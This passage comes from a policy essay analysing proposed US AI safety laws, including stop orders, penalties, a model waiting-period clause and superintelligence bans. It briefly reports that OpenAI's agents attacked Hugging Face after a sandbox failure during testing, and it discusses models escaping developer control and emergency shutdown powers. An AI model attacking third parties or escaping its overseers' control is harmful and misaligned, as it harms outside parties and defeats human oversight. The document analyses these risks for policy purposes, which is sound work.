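Anthropic's draft also requires that the risk come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused deaths or damage on that scale. The test concerns future risk, so a small incident could still serve as evidence, but the government would have to persuade a judge that something much worse was close.

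Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. But Bullock adds that even people who take safety seriously might limit those powers if they thought a president would use them against a company he disliked.

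Going to court also takes time. If a hearing takes three days to arrange, the fictional developer's agents take another 72 million actions before the judge hears the case. One compromise would let the Commerce Secretary order an immediate stop that lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it. To get an extension, the government would have to show the judge its evidence, in private if necessary, so an unjustified stop would end after two weeks. Two weeks is still long enough to hurt a company, so the law should also require the Secretary to disclose publicly at least that the order was issued.

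The Kill Switch Act shows how definitions can defeat a law's purpose. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack began in a test that used an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have covered the attack.

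A stop order also has to cover an activity, such as all tool use by the company's most capable models, rather than a named checkpoint. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, researchers moved experiments to other models, and an order against a named checkpoint would allow the same move.

### What a breach costs

The Kill Switch Act has penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. SAFE would have civil penalties too, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

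Whether such fines deter anyone depends on what a breach is worth. If an auditor has a chance p of catching it and the developer gains G, the fine F must satisfy

p × F > G.

Suppose the fictional developer saves 20 days by ignoring a 60-day waiting period. At $10.3 million a day, those days are worth at least $206 million. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the fine has to exceed $412 million to deter the developer. A fine of $2 million a day for 60 days comes to only $120 million, so breaking the rule would still be profitable. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $1.2 billion, which would be enough. A maximum of $1 million per violation, as in California, would work only if each forbidden job counted as a separate violation and there were hundreds of them.

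The gain could be much larger than this if being first is worth more than the money saved. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and a year of fines at $20 million a day would come to about 0.6% of that. The law should therefore also include a penalty that money can't cover. For example, a developer that breaks an internal-use rule could lose permission to let agents merge code until an assessor has checked the repair, which would remove the advantage it hoped to gain from the breach.

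Individuals can be liable too. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would require executives to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would probably have claims checked before swearing to them, such as the claim that no restricted checkpoint touched the training code.

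SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text imposes liability without fault, Hugging Face could seek compensation without proving how OpenAI's sandbox failed. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability would give OpenAI's blueprint its force, but notes that the blueprint states liability as a single principle and leaves the workable standard for later. Liability also does little about a hidden flaw in the next model, because nobody can sue until the flaw causes harm.

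### When the duties begin

Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem. The next table shows how many checkpoints the fictional developer would start using before each step.

| Step | Time after enactment | New checkpoints by then |
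|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act: rules due | 90 days | 6 |
| FRONTIER, July text: rules due | 180 days | 12 |
| FRONTIER, July text: frameworks and audits due | One year | 26 |
| SAFE: most duties begin | 18 months | 39 |

If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in the 18 months between enactment and the start of the duties. It would rise, for example, from 12 hours to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach about 71 hours.

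CAISI would need time to hire evaluators, publish draft standards and consider comments, and a hurried rule might lose in court. But some duties do not depend on new standards. Developers already have job schedulers and logs, so Congress could require them to preserve those records from the day of enactment and to start fingerprinting new checkpoints within 30 days. The statute could also set a temporary limit that applies until CAISI replaces it. CAISI would then start its work with 18 months of records, and companies would gain nothing by delaying the rulemaking.

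Annual outside audits in Illinois will begin in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, also provides for outside audits. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

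The Accord is therefore at least a year ahead of Illinois, but it is voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding". Schiff objects that moral authority is not enough to overcome the companies' profit motive and collective action problem (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A company that keeps a burdensome promise may fall behind rivals that ignore it. The December deadline is still useful, because auditors hired now can learn how the companies' records work before any law adds to what they check.

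No federal bill is close to certain to become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats voting together would still need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans are supportive, including Maloy. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue". States may act sooner. California has already put forward proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

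### A model clause

The following clause turns a waiting period into a legal duty. The numbers are illustrative.

> (a) For 30 days after a developer records a set of covered weights, no AI system using those weights may, directly or through another AI system, change protected code, produce training data for another covered model, or start a training run above 10^24 operations. The same limits apply to any set that the developer has not recorded.
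>
> (b) Covered weights are those that took more than 10^25 operations to train, counting the training of every model that the developer used to make them. The agency may change this number.
>
> (c) Any change to covered weights makes a new set. A developer records a set by sending the set's fingerprint to the agency after a server first loads the set.
>
> (d) Protected code is code that trains, scores or monitors covered models, or controls access to them.
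>
> (e) A model may learn from its own attempts during its reinforcement learning.
>
> (f) Affiliates and contractors count as part of the developer. Training runs that contribute to one model count as one run.

Without the exception in paragraph (e), a developer using reinforcement learning might have to wait 30 days between training steps, because the method trains a model on its own attempts and changes its weights at every step.

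A developer that wanted to avoid the wait might try any of the following.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Rename the model | The fingerprint stays the same, so the wait continues |
| Change one weight | The new set needs its own 30 days |
| Split the model into ten specialists | Each one inherits the original's compute and has its own wait |
| Distil it into a smaller model | The smaller model inherits the teacher's compute and has its own wait |
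| Retrain it every two weeks | The research agents stay two or three checkpoints behind the newest |
| Move the work to a subsidiary | The subsidiary is part of the developer |
| Have an older model merge the new one's code | The developer breaches (a) |

The clause works best against renaming and small changes because altering the weights delays the developer. An engineer who changes one weight to hide a checkpoint only restarts the wait. Ordinary changes need not cause extra delay. For example, a company that stores a compressed copy of a model to save memory can record the copy and the original on the same day, so that both waits end together.

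The clause works less well when the new model's knowledge gets out by another route. For example, an engineer could ask the model how to improve the training code and then type in the answer. The clause would still slow the loop, because people work much more slowly than agents, but someone could also paste in a thousand lines at once. Extending the ban to ideas would be unenforceable. The law could instead require the developer to label code that a restricted model wrote, and an auditor could compare samples of merged code with that model's output.

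Like the state laws, the clause also fails to cover some models retrained from scratch. A new model that uses an architecture the agents discovered, but none of the old model's weights or outputs, isn't covered if it takes only 8 × 10^24 operations to train. The agency therefore needs power to lower the threshold, which FRONTIER's July text doesn't give it. The clause also doesn't cover a model that gets powerful new tools after finishing its wait, which would need a separate rule on permissions.

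Under SAFE, CAISI could perhaps impose such a rule without further legislation, since a new model is an input to the development of the next. But a court might read "inputs" to mean only chips and data, so it would be safer for Congress to include internal models in the definition.

### Bans on superintelligence

Some people want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and think a speed limit on AI development is too weak. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds emerging bipartisan support for measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. Congress could, for example, pause advanced development until a new agency is running, then have that agency enforce a permanent prohibition.

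The argument for a ban is that some mistakes can't be undone. If a company may one day lose the ability to stop its models, as Häggström fears, a rule that delays that by 30 days doesn't address the danger. Licensing might even make matters worse by giving a reckless project official approval.

A ban still needs a defined limit on capability, and nobody knows which measurable level corresponds to superintelligence. Inspectors would also need job logs, power readings and lists of checkpoints to check whether companies had exceeded the limit. Someone who favours a ban can therefore support much of what these bills contain. SAFE might come close to a pause if CAISI set the permitted growth in capabilities at zero, though a court could well decide that Congress hadn't meant to delegate so large a decision.

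### Fear of the regulator and of the largest firms

thezvi, who favours stronger regulation, reads Anthropic's draft as evidence that the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, co-author of the proposal to regulate companies rather than models, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Bullock's more favourable view depends partly on how far one trusts the executive branch. The suspension in June makes his concern reasonable. It is a better argument for time limits and quick review by a judge than for letting only a probable catastrophe justify a stop.

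Another worry is that safety rules protect the largest firms from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, while a network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Transformer takes the endorsements as a sign that the companies don't expect compliance to be burdensome. A start-up might conclude that the leading companies don't mind the cost of compliance because they can afford it more easily than anyone else.

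The spending thresholds answer much of this objection, since a firm that spends less than $1 billion in three years wouldn't need a framework or an audit under FRONTIER. But a company just over the threshold would need much the same auditors as one ten times its size. The objection applies more strongly to Jayapal's framework, because Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and again every ten years, which would give established companies a chance to lobby against each new rival.

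Companies also complain about having to follow many sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the group's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions.

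FRONTIER's July text would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision makes the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stronger laws, as they could under SAFE and MONITOR. Anthropic's draft would override some of those laws. For this subject, the case for a federal minimum seems stronger. It leaves companies with up to 50 sets of rules, but few of those are likely to concern internal research at a handful of firms. It also preserves the Illinois audits if a federal regulator is slow or unwilling to act.

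### China and open-weight models

Congress can make American companies wait but not Chinese ones, so a long waiting period could use up much of the American lead over China, especially once AI does most of the research. Schiff's collective action argument supports binding rules at home, where one law can hold every competitor back equally, but it doesn't extend to foreign companies that the law can't bind.

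Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, raise a similar problem, because anyone can download one and use it for AI research the same day. The model clause partly addresses this, since it applies when a developer loads a set of weights, whoever trained them. A covered company could not avoid its own waiting period by switching its agents to a new foreign model, provided it could establish how much compute the model had taken to train. The clause would not stop a smaller American company or a foreign laboratory from making the same switch.

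The law could let the agency shorten the wait if foreign models came within a set margin of American ones in capability. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate the threat, so the agency would need to measure it independently. This is fairly easy for open-weight models, which CAISI can download and test. If a Chinese company kept a model to itself, the agency would have to rely on intelligence reports, and American companies would know even less than the agency about whether the wait was justified.
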